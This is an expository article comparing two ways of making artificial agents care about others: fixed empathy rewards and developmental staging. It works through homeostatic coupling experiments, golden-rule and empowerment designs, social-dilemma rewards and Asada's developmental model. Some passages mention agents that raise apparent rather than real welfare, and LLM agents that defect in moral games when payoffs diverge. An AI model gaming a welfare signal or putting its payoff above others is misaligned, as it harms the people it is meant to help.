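# Growing empathy in stages or rewarding it directly in artificial agents

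## Two ways to make an artificial agent care about others

Artificial empathy is the study of machines that respond to the feelings and needs of others. Researchers have worked on such machines since the early 1990s, as Lim and Yalçin recount in *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026), and have mostly focused on giving them faces, gestures and voices that suit the mood of the person in front of them. A machine can express empathy this way without having any reason to help that person. To give it one, designers can either reward it from the start whenever others seem to fare better, or raise it through an ordered series of experiences with a caregiver present. Some researchers hold a third view, that concern for others in humans comes mostly from a few innate social drives and ordinary experience, and that the same might be true in machines.

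Suppose a household robot looks after a woman who lives alone. She slips, hurts her wrist and sits on the kitchen floor crying. To help her, the robot has to notice her distress, work out what would help and do that instead of continuing to mop.

One team of engineers builds this robot with a fixed empathy reward, a term in the reward function that is set before training, stays unchanged, and rises with another's welfare or signs of it. Their term goes up when the cameras and microphones pick up less crying and slower breathing. They then train the robot on the whole job at once, in thousands of simulated homes. The term tracks apparent welfare, which is the woman's welfare as the robot senses or estimates it. This can differ from how she is really doing, for example if she stops crying because she has fainted.

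Lim and Yalçin leave out the reward term and instead propose developmental staging, which means training an agent in a planned order so that it acquires each ability before the ones that build on it. Their robot would first learn to look after its own body. They suggest that a low battery could be its equivalent of hunger, and a hot motor its equivalent of being too warm. It would then spend months with a patient caregiver, learning which faces and voices go with which states. It would fetch a blanket for someone who is cold, and would meet a crying stranger only at the end.

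### Reward, policy and value

Both robots learn by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the numerical rewards that follow. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual formal description. At each step the agent observes a state s (crying woman, robot by the sink) and takes an action a. The world moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′|s, a), and a reward function r(s, a, s′) assigns the step a number. The agent's policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent tries to learn a policy with a high expected return, where the return is the sum of the rewards up to the end of the episode.

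Nobody shows the robot the right action, so it has to explore by sometimes trying actions that don't look best on present evidence. Otherwise it would never find out that an ice pack works better than a cheerful song. Exploration lowers reward in the short run, and a robot that never stopped exploring would give poor care.

Rewards often arrive late, so most agents also learn a value function: an estimate of how much future reward a situation or plan will bring. A common way of learning it nudges the old estimate toward what happened next:

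V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + V(s′) − V(s) ]

Here α is a small step size, say 0.1. Suppose handing over an ice pack stops the crying, gives the agent a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The state "beside the woman, holding the ice pack" starts with a value of 0. One success raises it to 0.1 and the next to 0.19. The second success also raises the value of the earlier state "at the open freezer" to 0.01, and that value keeps rising with practice, although opening the freezer is never itself rewarded.

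The engineers write the reward function, and in the fixed case it never changes. The agent learns the value function, which changes with every episode and covers situations the engineers never thought about. In the agents that Yoshida and Man (2025) trained for *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, one neural network outputs both the value prediction and the action probabilities, while the reward comes from a separate fixed formula. "The robot values comforting people" may therefore mean either that the engineers made comforting people rewarding, or that the robot has learned that it leads to something else it gets rewarded for, such as a grateful owner plugging in the charger.

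Two robots with identical reward functions can still end up with different value functions because, as Narvekar and colleagues note, the experience an agent collects depends on its current policy, which earlier tasks have shaped. A robot that learned early to keep away from loud noises will rarely approach a crying person, and so will rarely learn that approaching is rewarded. This is called path dependence, meaning that what an agent learns depends on the order of its training and not only on what it included. Training in stages can therefore affect what an agent learns even if the reward function stays the same.

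### Feeling, knowing and helping

"Empathy" covers several things that can occur separately in people, and more easily so in machines. The simplest is emotional contagion, in which one individual catches another's feeling without understanding where it came from. *The emergence of human prosociality*, a review of how concern for others develops, reports that the sound of another baby crying sets newborns off too, whereas a different noise of the same volume does not, and neither does a recording of their own cries.

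Affective empathy is a state in which another's feelings change one's own. *What is Sympathy?* (Malbois, 2022) distinguishes it from contagion by requiring that the person stay aware that the feeling belongs to someone else. In Malbois's example, a friend who meets Alma, whose grandmother has just died, may feel Alma's sadness from Alma's point of view. Cognitive empathy is knowing what another feels without necessarily being moved by it, as when a poker player reads an opponent's fear. Sympathy is feeling for someone out of concern for them, from one's own point of view, and the feeling need not match theirs. Malbois gives the example of a person who worries about a friend who is thrilled to be going wingsuit flying.

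None of these guarantees that anyone will help. A newborn who cries along with another does nothing to help it. Malbois argues that affective empathy does not directly move anyone to act, because the shared sadness comes with an impulse to look after "myself" and the empathiser knows that she is not the one in trouble. She compares it to imagining a lion in pursuit, which does not make anybody run. The shared feeling often leads to sympathy, but it can also become personal distress, where people are upset by their own discomfort and the easiest way to relieve it may be to leave the room. *Attachment Insecurity and Altruistic Behavior among Chinese Adolescents* cites earlier studies in which sympathy tended to go with helping, while personal distress was unrelated or negatively related to helping when people could get away from the sufferer.

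Knowing what someone feels can even serve a hostile purpose. *Cognitive Empathy and the Dark Triad* reports that some researchers think narcissistic people manipulate others by reading their emotions. Psychopathy is a more famous but less certain example. Many writers hold that psychopathic people read others' emotions normally but do not share them. However, *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* cites two meta-analyses that found deficits in both abilities.

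Sympathy comes closest to a motive for helping, but people who feel it don't always help. Malbois notes that they may lack the means, helping may require too great a sacrifice, or someone they care about more may need help at the same moment. Consistent with this, *Moral Thinking and Empathy in Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Children and Adolescents* cites Eisenberg and Miller's finding that empathy had correlations of only 0.10 to 0.36 with prosocial or cooperative behaviour. Even the highest of these correlations accounts for only about 13 per cent of the variation between people.

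Yoshida and Man used a simulation to separate knowing about another's need from acting on it. One agent, the Possessor, has food and at each step either eats it or passes it to a Partner who cannot reach any. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. High energy drops to Low with probability 0.1 per step, and only food restores it. When the Possessor could see the Partner's energy but had only its own need to regulate, it rarely passed food, much like a Possessor that could not see the Partner's energy. This result was almost inevitable, because passing food always carries a risk for the Possessor and brings it no gain. It is still a useful reminder to engineers that a good emotion detector will not by itself make a robot kind.

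### What an upbringing would mean for a machine

A curriculum usually means an ordering of tasks. Narvekar and colleagues illustrate it with Quick Chess, a game that prepares children for real chess. The children begin with only pawns on a five-by-five board, then add the king, and progress through fuller versions to the whole game. More generally, a curriculum is a graph of experiences whose arrows show which must come before others, so one lesson can build on several earlier ones. For the household robot, "recognise pain in a face" and "move safely near a person" might both lead into "help someone who has fallen".

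A critical period is a stretch of learning in which experience has effects that later experience cannot fully undo or replace. Many skills are useful to learn early but can be learned just as well later, so they have no critical period. Engineers could create a critical period in a machine by sharply cutting the step size of the face-reading part of the network after a certain date. One could also arise unplanned, if early training left the network in a state that later training could not change. Researchers can test for either kind by giving the same lessons to an agent that starts late and seeing whether it catches up.

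Caregiver scaffolding is help from a more capable partner who adjusts the difficulty and feedback to what the learner can do. Unlike a curriculum, which can be complete before training begins, scaffolding requires a person or program to watch the learner and respond. Lim and Yalçin describe a simple example, a robot that learned from human caregivers who expressed praise, prohibition, comfort and bids for attention. They also cite the Leonardo robot. Cynthia Breazeal's group used the tones adults use with infants to teach it that a Big Bird toy was good and a Cookie Monster toy was bad. Proposed stages of empathy, such as those in the roboticist Minoru Asada's model of empathy development, go well beyond what either robot did.

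### Reward and schedule are separate choices

Staging sets the order of a robot's experiences, and an empathy reward defines what counts as success. An engineer can use either one without the other, so a robot can have staging, an empathy reward, both, or neither.

The robot with neither earns reward for clean floors and a full battery, in whatever homes it happens to be placed. It may well learn to predict when its owner will cry, because crying people leave tissues on the floor, but it has no reason to comfort her. The Possessors that regulated only their own energy were much simpler agents of the same kind.

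The other way is to add a fixed empathy reward and train everything at once. Yoshida and Man also built small agents of this kind, using homeostatic coupling, which makes another agent's bodily need count as part of one's own. The Possessor's need became D = D(possessor) + 0.5 × D(partner), and its reward was proportional to any fall in D. With this change, the Possessor passed food to the Partner, and both agents lasted far longer. A coupled Possessor that could not see the Partner's energy fed it more or less indiscriminately, while one that could see it passed food more often when the Partner was low. Sanyal (2026) argues in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* that coupling differs from a welfare bonus, because in his own hand-written controller the partner's distress enters the agent's sense of its own need before any plan is scored. The distinction makes little practical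 difference for Yoshida and Man's agents. Their reward is calculated from the coupled need, so it rises when the partner recovers, which is enough to count as a fixed empathy reward.

A robot could also combine the two approaches. Its reward would include the empathy term from the start, and it would meet situations in a planned order, so that it could tell pain from anger before it encountered a crying stranger. Neither Yoshida and Man nor Sanyal trained an agent in stages, so their results are evidence only about the reward.

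The remaining robot has the upbringing but no empathy reward, and it is the hard case because its motive must come from another source. Suppose the caregiver praises it for fetching the blanket. The praise counts as reward, but not as an empathy reward, since it depends on the caregiver's approval and not on anyone's welfare. The robot will learn to put a high value on fetching blankets. But if the praise stops and learning continues, that value will decline under the update rule given above. At a step size of 0.1, a value of 0.9 falls to about 0.31 after ten unpraised errands. Real agents are more complicated, but anyone who thinks staging can replace an empathy reward must still explain what prevents this unlearning. A critical period would prevent it, if machines can have one. So would some early link between the robot's own needs and other people's, though such a link starts to look like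 a reward.

So the remaining dispute is about what staging adds once an agent has an empathy reward, and whether staging could ever replace that reward. Experiments on either question need care, because in Narvekar and colleagues' definition each task in a curriculum has its own reward function. Quick Chess, for example, adds the objective of keeping the king alive when the king is introduced. If a robot trained in stages turns out kinder than one that wasn't, the cause may be the order of the stages or a change in the reward. A fair comparison holds the reward and the total amount of experience constant and varies only the order.

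### Robustness and generality

People who favour staging claim it has two benefits. One is robustness, which here means continuing to help others when incentives, power or circumstances change. The household robot is robust if it still stops for the crying woman after its owner's son offers it a bonus for finishing the floors by six, or after an upgrade gives it control of the door locks and the phone. An empathy reward alone does not guarantee this. Sanyal varied how strongly his agent's need was coupled to its partner's, from 0 to 1, and how fast both agents burned energy. When energy use was low, the agent carried food to its partner at every coupling strength he tried from 0.25 upward, but when energy use was medium or high, it never did at any strength. The runs were deterministic and lasted 18 steps in a one-dimensional corridor, so the numbers mean little outside it, but they show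 that an agent can keep its concern and still stop helping because circumstances got worse.

The other claimed benefit is generality, meaning that the agent can extend its help to new individuals, new kinds of being and new needs. The robot that learned from one woman's tears should also respond to a visitor who goes silent when he is in pain, to the neighbour's injured dog, and to someone having a panic attack, who needs something other than an ice pack.

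Research on curricula is somewhat encouraging here, though less than it may seem. *Curriculum-Guided Acquisition of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience* (2026) credits curriculum learning with faster training and better generalisation. The measures that Narvekar and colleagues list are how soon a learner reaches a set score on the target task, its initial and final performance on that task, and the total reward it collects along the way. A robot could do well on all of them and still ignore the dog, or drop the woman for the six o'clock bonus.

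Robustness and generality can also conflict. If engineers freeze a robot's early concern for its caregiver so that later incentives can't weaken it, they may also freeze whom the robot cares about and what it recognizes as suffering.

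## The case for rewarding an agent for others' welfare

The best argument for an empathy reward is that it gives an agent a motive to help other people, whereas knowledge about them does not. Engineers can supply that motive by adding a single term to the reward function.

Language models have absorbed a huge amount of writing about fairness and kindness, but agents built on them don't always act on it. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), such agents played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where each player gains by betraying the other although both would do better if neither did. They also played public goods games, where everyone is tempted to let others contribute. The agents often failed to behave morally even when the situation was explicitly presented as a moral one, particularly when moral behavior lowered their own payoff. This counts against the idea that understanding people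 is enough to make an agent care about them. It doesn't prove that a reward for others' welfare would have fixed the problem, because the models had been through many kinds of training.

Another practical advantage of an empathy reward is that its formula shows whose welfare counts and how much. Engineers can also change the weight and retrain the agent, or remove the term and see whether the agent stops helping. Sanyal ran a similar test on his hand-written controller. The agent stopped helping when he cut the link between the partner's distress and the agent's own need, or fed it a wrong reading of the partner's energy. A sham operation that left the link intact changed nothing. Testing an upbringing this way would mean repeating it with a stage missing, which could take months.

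### Reward as relief of a need

The designer still has to decide what the reward should measure. Yoshida and Man based their choice on homeostatic reinforcement learning, a theory of why food, water and warmth are rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin (2014) proposed the theory in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* to join two older accounts of animal behaviour, one in which animals keep variables such as temperature and blood glucose near fixed setpoints and one in which they learn whatever actions bring reward. The second account did not explain what makes something rewarding.

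In the theory, the animal's internal state H is a list of such variables, and its drive D(H) is the distance of that state from the setpoint. The general formula raises each deviation to a power n, adds the results and takes the m-th root. If an outcome changes the internal state by K, its reward is the fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Water is therefore rewarding to a thirsty animal and punishing to one that has drunk too much. With suitable exponents in the drive function, food becomes more rewarding the hungrier the animal is. Suppose the drive is the square of an energy shortfall and a meal restores 0.1 units. A meal that cuts the shortfall from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers the drive from 0.25 to 0.16, a reward of 0.09. A meal that cuts the shortfall from 0.1 to zero gives a reward of only 0.01.

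Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal maximising its total discounted reward also minimises its total discounted deviation from the setpoint. Discounting means multiplying each reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. The proof needs discounting because without it, rises and falls in drive cancel out, and the total reward depends only on the animal's starting and final states. An animal that nearly starved before eating would then earn the same total reward as one that never went hungry, if both started and finished in the same state.

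The same problem would affect a robot whose reward included someone else's drive. Without discounting, it would get the same reward for helping the woman on the kitchen floor in the evening as for helping her at once, so long as she was equally well by the end. Yoshida and Man set the discount factor γ to 0.99, so relief that comes 100 steps late counts for about 37 per cent as much as immediate relief.

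Animals also act before a need arises. Alcohol lowers body temperature, and animals that repeatedly receive it after a particular signal learn to start warming themselves at the signal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned to do the same because, under the theory, preventing a deviation brings more reward than letting it happen. An agent that shared another's need could presumably learn to bring food before the other was hungry.

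### Three experiments with shared need

Yoshida and Man set the weight of the partner's drive, w, at 0.5 in their coupled agents. They compared four kinds of agent, which differed in whether they could observe the partner's energy and whether they had the coupling. They trained each kind 20 times in each of three small worlds. In every world, a run ended early if either agent's energy went too far out of range, so the length of a run measured how well the pair did together.

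The first world was the food-sharing task, modelled on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. A run ended when either agent had been Low for ten steps in a row, or after 2,000 steps. Only the coupled agents learned to keep runs from ending early, whether or not they could see the Partner's energy.

Helping took more work in the second world. The Possessor moved along a row of five positions, with food at the right end and a trapped Partner at the left. To help, it had to walk right, pick up food, carry it past the point where it could have eaten it, and hand it over. Energy was now a continuous number that fell by 0.003 per step and rose by 0.1 with each meal, and the drive was its squared distance from zero. The Possessor was still fairly selfish with a coupling weight of 0.5, because, if we ignore the walk, passing a meal lowers the coupled drive more than eating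 it only when the Partner's shortfall is roughly twice the Possessor's own. Again, only the coupled agents learned to help.

In the third world, both agents roamed a two-dimensional field, gathering and sharing food. An agent whose energy fell below −0.7 could no longer move, and at each step an accident had a 0.0005 chance of reducing an agent's energy to that level. In one run with coupling, a red agent fetched a food pellet for a stranded blue one, which then moved again. Selfish agents did not learn to help, even though either could be the next to need rescuing.

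Yoshida and Man (2024) reported the same pattern in an earlier version of this work, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, where each meal in the field restored 0.3 instead of 0.1. The result therefore doesn't depend on the 0.1 value, although both versions come from the same two researchers.

### One choice worked through

The food-sharing task shows how the coupling changes a decision. Yoshida and Man defined the drive as −ln P, where P is the desirability of a state, set at 0.95 for High energy and 0.05 for Low. The drive is therefore 0.051 for High and 2.996 for Low. Suppose the Possessor is High and the Partner is Low. If the Possessor eats, it stays High and the Partner stays Low. If it passes the food, the Partner becomes High, but the Possessor has a 0.1 chance of dropping to Low. The Possessor's expected drive is then 0.9 × 0.051 + 0.1 × 2.996 = 0.346.

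| Action | Possessor's expected drive | Partner's drive | Total without coupling | Total with w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 0.051 | 2.996 | 0.051 | 1.549 |
| Pass | 0.346 | 0.051 | 0.346 | 0.371 |

Lower is better, so the uncoupled Possessor eats and the coupled one passes. Passing gives the Possessor a 0.1 chance of the jump from 0.051 to 2.996, but it saves the Partner that whole jump, weighted by w. The size of the jump cancels out, so passing is better whenever w is greater than 0.1, the probability of decay. This calculation covers only one step, while the trained agents also took later steps into account.

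If both agents are Low, the same calculation has the Possessor eat first for any w below 1. This seems sensible for a carer that has to keep functioning.

Suppose the coupled Possessor is High but can't see the Partner. By the one-step sums, it should pass food whenever the chance that the Partner is Low exceeds one in nine. After the Partner eats, that chance is zero at the Possessor's next decision, then 0.10, then 0.19, so the Possessor would pass food at every third decision. About four in five of those meals would go to a Partner that was still High. This fits how Yoshida and Man's trained agents behaved. They fed the Partner indiscriminately, which left its drive more variable in the second world. Handing out an unneeded blanket does little harm, but a robot that handed out painkillers this way would be dangerous, so an agent motivated to help still has to know who needs what.

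The threshold of 0.1 also applies only to this task. Sanyal's one-step version started the Possessor at an energy of 0.55 and the partner at 0.20, so the Possessor would also benefit from eating. His controller passed the food only when the coupling weight reached about 0.91. At a weight of 0.95, the Possessor finished with 0.54 and the partner with 0.44, compared with 0.79 and 0.19 without coupling. In his corridor task, a weight of 0.25 had been enough when energy use was low. Engineers can adjust an empathy reward easily, but they may have to do so for each new setting, because a weight that makes a robot share in one home may be too low in another.

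### Putting oneself in the other's place

Yoshida and Man's coupled drive used the partner's energy level, and their simulator supplied it. An older design avoids this by having the agent judge the other's situation from its own experience. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, took the idea from the golden rule. Their agent first learns how much future reward it can expect in each state. It then imagines swapping places with another individual, looks up the value of that imagined state, and chooses actions by a weighted average:

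selfishness × own value + (1 − selfishness) × value in the other's place

With selfishness set to 1, the agent is an ordinary learner. Concern for others enters through the learned value function, not the reward, so the agent's estimate of what is good for others changes as it learns what is good for itself.

Bussmann and colleagues tested this idea in two grid worlds, with five training runs of each version. In the first, a robot earned 1 point for each step it survived in a room with a wandering cat. When the two collided, whichever was above or to the right harmed the other. More selfish robots harmed the cat more often and survived longer, because harming the cat removed the only danger in the room. Less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually survived without harming it. A standard learner with a hand-written penalty of 100 points for harming the cat also did less harm, but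 someone had to foresee the harm to the cat.

In the second world, a robot and a person collected nine batteries. The first battery each of them picked up was worth 1 point, the second 0.9, and so on. If one of them took all nine, the pair earned 5.4 points in total, while a split of five and four earned them 7.4. The division was most equal at a selfishness of 0.5. At 0.25, the robot took fewer batteries than the person.

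Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge that they had to build a lot into their method. Their program generated the swapped view even when the robot couldn't see the cat. The method also assumes that others want what the agent wants. They note that a robot may be rewarded for plugging itself into a wall socket, which would be bad for a cat.

### Giving others more options

If engineers can't tell what someone wants, they might reward a helper for leaving that person more options. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained a helper whose reward was the amount of choice open to another agent, the leader. One of their measures counts the states the leader could reach within a set number of steps. A simpler one is the entropy of the leader's next move, which measures how unpredictable that move is. The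 entropy is 2 bits if the leader is equally likely to go in any of four directions, and zero if it has only one possible move.

The helper learned to open a door for the leader by standing on a switch. In a foraging game where two agents had to approach an apple from different sides, the helper brought the leader about as much food as a helper that shared the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three helpers trained on a measure of the leader's choice protected the leader better than helpers trained on the leader's actual reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that this was because the measure gives feedback at every step, while the leader is caught less often.

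They also found that in one maze, a helper that looked only a short way ahead blocked the leader from an apple it could have reached without help. The apple lay at the end of a dead-end passage, and the helper blocked the entrance because a dead end offers few options. Looking further ahead fixed this. But a person may still prefer a situation with few options, such as spending the afternoon in an armchair, and may not want a robot to keep steering her out of it. In the foraging and tag games, the researchers also calculated the helper's reward directly from the leader's policy, which nobody could do with a person.

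Later work has made the idea more practical. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) introduced a version that rewards the assistant when the human's actions strongly influence what happens next. An agent can learn this version without a model of the human. Assistants trained this way helped simulated partners in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, and in harder versions of an existing grid-world test. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the principle to programming assistants, training a language model to write the longest continuation that is still predictable enough, then stop and leave the next real decision to the programmer. Assistants like these may suit users who know what they want, but they are less obviously right for someone who has fainted and needs one particular thing.

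### When several others count

A household usually has more than one person, so the reward has to combine their welfare somehow. Researchers have studied this mostly in sequential social dilemmas, games in which behaviour that benefits each player in the short run leaves the group worse off. In Clean Up, agents earn a point for each apple they eat, but apples stop growing when the river gets too dirty, and cleaning it earns no points. In Harvest, apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby.

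The simplest way to reward an agent for others' welfare is to give it a weighted sum, α × own reward + (1 − α) × others' reward. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, credit Peysakhovich and Lerer with showing that such a sum makes agents more likely to settle on cooperation in stag hunts, where hunters do best together but hunting alone is safer.

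Another remedy penalises inequality by taking reward from an agent for being ahead of others, for being behind them, or both. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) tested both penalties. In groups of five agents penalised for being ahead, two regularly cleaned up large amounts of waste, and the group did well. Penalising agents for being behind helped more in commons games such as Harvest, where even a few such agents could sustain cooperation by punishing those who took too much. Wei and colleagues combined concern for others' reward with concern for equality, and applied both to expected future rewards. In both games, this produced more total reward and more equality than ordinary learners or inequality-averse ones achieved. In their analysis, concern for others' reward led agents to contribute, and concern for equality made the contributions mutual.

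All these agents read the others' rewards directly, which is impossible with people and unlikely between robots from rival manufacturers. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removed the need for this access by returning to something like the golden-rule idea. Each agent learns a model of its own reward and applies it to what it observes happening to others, to estimate what it would have earned in their place. The researchers trained each final version of their agents eight times from scratch in three dilemmas.

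The effect of the social term is clearest in Escape Room. With five agents, at least three must pull a lever at the same time, each losing 1 point, so that the other two can leave through a door and gain 10 points each. The best possible total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17. Self-interested agents never learned to pull the lever, because doing so only benefits others. Agents rewarded according to their own estimates of how others were doing did learn to pull it, and the best of them reached 17, as did agents that saw the true rewards.

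In Clean Up, the most productive agents were rewarded for the average of the others' true rewards, and they gathered 1,530 apples per episode. But the poorest agent got nothing for the whole run, and the two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning. Agents averse to inequality, working from estimates rather than true rewards, gathered about 12 per cent fewer apples in total, but each took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the work. A reward based on the sum of others' welfare may therefore be high even when one agent does all the work. Engineers have to choose what "others' welfare" means, because training doesn't determine it.

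A badly chosen social term can even make agents hostile. In Mohamed and colleagues' version of Harvest, agents can fire a beam that takes 1 point from the user and 50 from the target. Agents that saw the true rewards and whose social term penalized being behind had a constant reason to fire at whoever was ahead. As a group, they averaged −1,935 points, far worse than agents with no social term.

Past rewards can also be a poor guide to who is ahead, whether an agent estimates them or sees them directly. An agent that has just eaten looks better off than one cleaning the river, although apples will soon grow for the cleaner. Mohamed and colleagues had their inequality-averse agents also consider a forecast of how well each agent's position would turn out. This worked when every agent saw the whole map. When each saw only the area around itself, the forecasts made agents react to inequalities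 that didn't exist, and cooperation collapsed. The agents still estimated others' rewards as accurately as before, and adding the forecast also ruined cooperation among agents that saw the true rewards. Agents that simply valued others' welfare, and used their estimates to adjust how strongly each action was reinforced rather than to change the reward itself, kept cooperating.

The main experiments also gave every agent the same reward function. When two of the five agents in Clean Up valued apples twice as much as the rest, none of the designs gave them more apples, whether the agents used estimates or true rewards. A robot that judges people by what it would want in their place will miss such differences in what people value, and the result suggests that some robots that judge people in other ways will miss them too.

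### How far the evidence reaches

Designers have begun to use such rewards on a much larger scale in language models. In *RLVER* (2025), a model talks to a simulated user whose emotion score changes after each reply, and the final score is the model's reward. This setup resembles the engineers' robot from the first section, but the reward depends on a score for the user's mood instead of microphones that register less crying. Because the score comes from the simulator, it measures apparent welfare, and a model trained to raise it may do so in ways that would not help a real person.

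The other experiments have mostly been tiny. Yoshida and Man's food-sharing agents had hidden layers of 16 units, a single need and a food that always met it. The simulator gave them the Partner's true energy, although in further runs they also learned to infer it from an outward display that both agents produced in the same way. The finding that observation alone produced no sharing depends partly on how Yoshida and Man defined reward. A Possessor that is already High gets no reward for staying High, so it loses nothing if the Partner's collapse ends the run. If it had earned a point for every step it survived, like Bussmann and colleagues' robot, it would have had a selfish reason to feed the Partner. Observation can lead to helping when helping already benefits the agent, but coupling is useful when it doesn't, which is the situation that matters most in a carer.

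The experiments provide less evidence on whether an agent would keep helping in a new setting. Yoshida and Man tested their agents in the same environment they had trained in, with the same kind of partner and the same incentives. The closest thing to a wider test is work by Tennant and colleagues, described in *MoralReason* (2025). They trained a language model on games with reward functions based on utilitarian ethics, which judges actions by their results for everyone, and on deontological ethics, which judges them by rules and duties. The model applied what it had learned to other games. *MoralReason* objects that those games were too similar to the training games, and the training too long, to show that the model had learned anything general.

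## The case for growing empathy in stages

Most people who want to bring robots up in stages work in developmental robotics, where engineers build machines that learn as infants do, partly to get better machines and partly to test theories about infants. Minoru Asada, a roboticist at Osaka University, gives the fullest statement of their view of empathy in *Towards Artificial Empathy* (2014). He proposes "affective developmental robotics", which means working out how human feelings develop by building robots that develop in a similar way. He expects such robots to have more authentic empathy than robots whose empathy an engineer has specified, and to cope better with situations nobody planned for.

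### From contagion to schadenfreude

Asada's sequence begins with emotional contagion. In one experiment he cites, a mouse watched another mouse receive an electric shock while a tone sounded. The observer later froze at the tone, although it had never been shocked itself. Asada suggests that contagion grows out of copying movements. An infant that copies a frown picks up some of the feeling that goes with it, without knowing that the feeling came from someone else.

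The later steps each depend on a clearer distinction between self and other, and on more control over one's own feelings.

| Response | The agent's feeling, compared with the other's | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional contagion | The same | A body that copies what it perceives |
| Affective and cognitive empathy | The same | A distinction between its own state and the other's |
| Sympathy and compassion | Different | The ability to hold back the matching feeling |
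| Envy and schadenfreude | Opposite | Stronger control, and a division of others into its own group and rivals |

A robot that had reached sympathy would recognize that the woman on the kitchen floor is frightened, then enter a calmer state of its own and fetch the ice pack. In Asada's ordering, the ability to observe oneself as if from outside comes after sympathy and before envy. His example is a person who perceives music as sad but enjoys it. Envy and schadenfreude (pleasure at another's misfortune) come last because the agent must first match the other person's feeling and then replace it with the opposite one.

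Alongside this sequence, Asada describes how an infant develops a self. At first it bangs, knocks and reaches for objects, and learns to time its movements to them. Then a caregiver becomes its main partner. The infant initially treats her actions as its own, partly because its senses are too immature to tell the two apart. As she gradually helps less, it discovers that some actions belong to someone else. Games such as throwing and catching a ball teach it to wait while she has her turn. Asada describes this change as a shift in the phase difference between the partners, from zero when they move together to 180 degrees when they take turns. Later, the child can switch from one partner to another, or to imaginary food in a game of make-believe. Learning to wait matters for empathy because, in his model, holding back an action and holding back a matching feeling rely on the same kind of mechanism.

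The last row of the table is a concern for anyone who hopes to raise a kind robot this way. The control that turns shared distress into sympathy also makes schadenfreude possible, and Asada says that which feeling results depends on whether the agent sees the other as part of its own group. He is modelling human development, including its unpleasant parts, so this isn't a flaw in the model. But a robot that grew up with one family could complete every stage and still enjoy the neighbours' misfortunes. Its designers would have to stop the process early or control how the robot decides who belongs to its group, and the sequence includes no method for either.

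The sequence also covers what an agent feels in more detail than why it would help. Asada notes that researchers have hardly studied how empathy relates to intrinsic motivation, the drive to do something for its own sake, and he leaves open whether designers should build that motivation in explicitly. Designers need an answer if they want to raise a robot through these stages without rewarding empathy.

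### What is wrong with specified empathy

Asada's examples of specified empathy are two lines of robots from Waseda University. Simulated hormones made WAMOEBA's emotional expressions depend on self-preservation, and WE-4RII had a very expressive face and body. He admires both but objects that the engineers specified almost everything they did, which left the robots little room to learn how to share a feeling with a person. He also thinks empathic behaviour written for one context is hard to extend to another.

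In an earlier paper, *Why Not Artificial Sympathy?*, Asada, Nagai and Ishihara (2012) make this complaint using the example of a doctor. She can infer an ordinary patient's distress from knowledge and experience and then operate, but often finds it hard to operate on her own child, whose distress she feels directly. They compare existing robots to the doctor with an ordinary patient, except that the robots follow if-then rules without understanding what any emotional state means. They propose specifying as little as possible and letting robots learn as much as possible among people. The example partly weakens their case, since a doctor too upset to operate can't treat the child. Asada's later model addresses this by making control over one's own feelings a separate stage.

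Lim and Yalçin explain the charge of inauthenticity by comparing two imitation castles. A theme park can reproduce the towers and parapets, but the result is more convincing if skilled artisans build it with eighteenth-century methods. They argue that people may likewise find a robot's empathy more authentic if it develops the way human empathy does. They also mention Sherry Turkle, a theorist who strongly opposes machines that put up an emotional façade. The woman on the floor might well feel deceived by a robot that only acts sorry. However, this argument is about what the robot owes her, and it gives no reason to expect the more authentic robot to help her more often.

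Asada's argument about limited behaviour is more relevant here, but it applies mainly to the measure of welfare. Engineers who use a fixed empathy reward specify that measure and leave the agent to learn how to behave. Yoshida and Man's agents, for example, worked out for themselves how to get food to a partner. But if the measure leaves out people who go silent when they are in pain, no amount of learned behaviour will make up for it.

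### Later abilities need earlier ones

Asada and others who favour staging rely on at least four arguments, and an engineer could accept one while rejecting the rest. The most basic concerns order. It runs as follows:

1. To help someone in distress, an agent needs something like sympathy: it must recognise the distress as the other person's and keep its own reaction under control.
2. Sympathy requires the agent to distinguish itself from others and to hold back a matching feeling.
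3. An agent can learn to do these things only by refining a simpler ability to match what others do and feel.
4. So it should learn matching first, then the distinction between self and other, and then control.

The argument depends most on the third premise. A model by Yukie Nagai and colleagues, which Asada describes, shows how it could be true for movement. Their robot's vision starts blurred and sharpens as the robot learns to link what it sees to its own motor commands. At first, its own arm and a person's arm look alike, so it links both to the same command. It keeps that link once it sees well enough to tell them apart. Seeing a person reach therefore still triggers the robot's own command for reaching, so it can imitate them.

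This is a plausible way for early limitations to have a lasting benefit. A robot that saw sharply from the start would never confuse the two arms, so it would have to learn the connection another way. It might be able to, and Asada gives no results for a sharp-sighted robot. He also acknowledges that the model concerns imitation, not empathy, though he considers the two closely linked. The person in front of the robot provided movements to watch, and nothing in Asada's description suggests a hidden reward or a motive to help.

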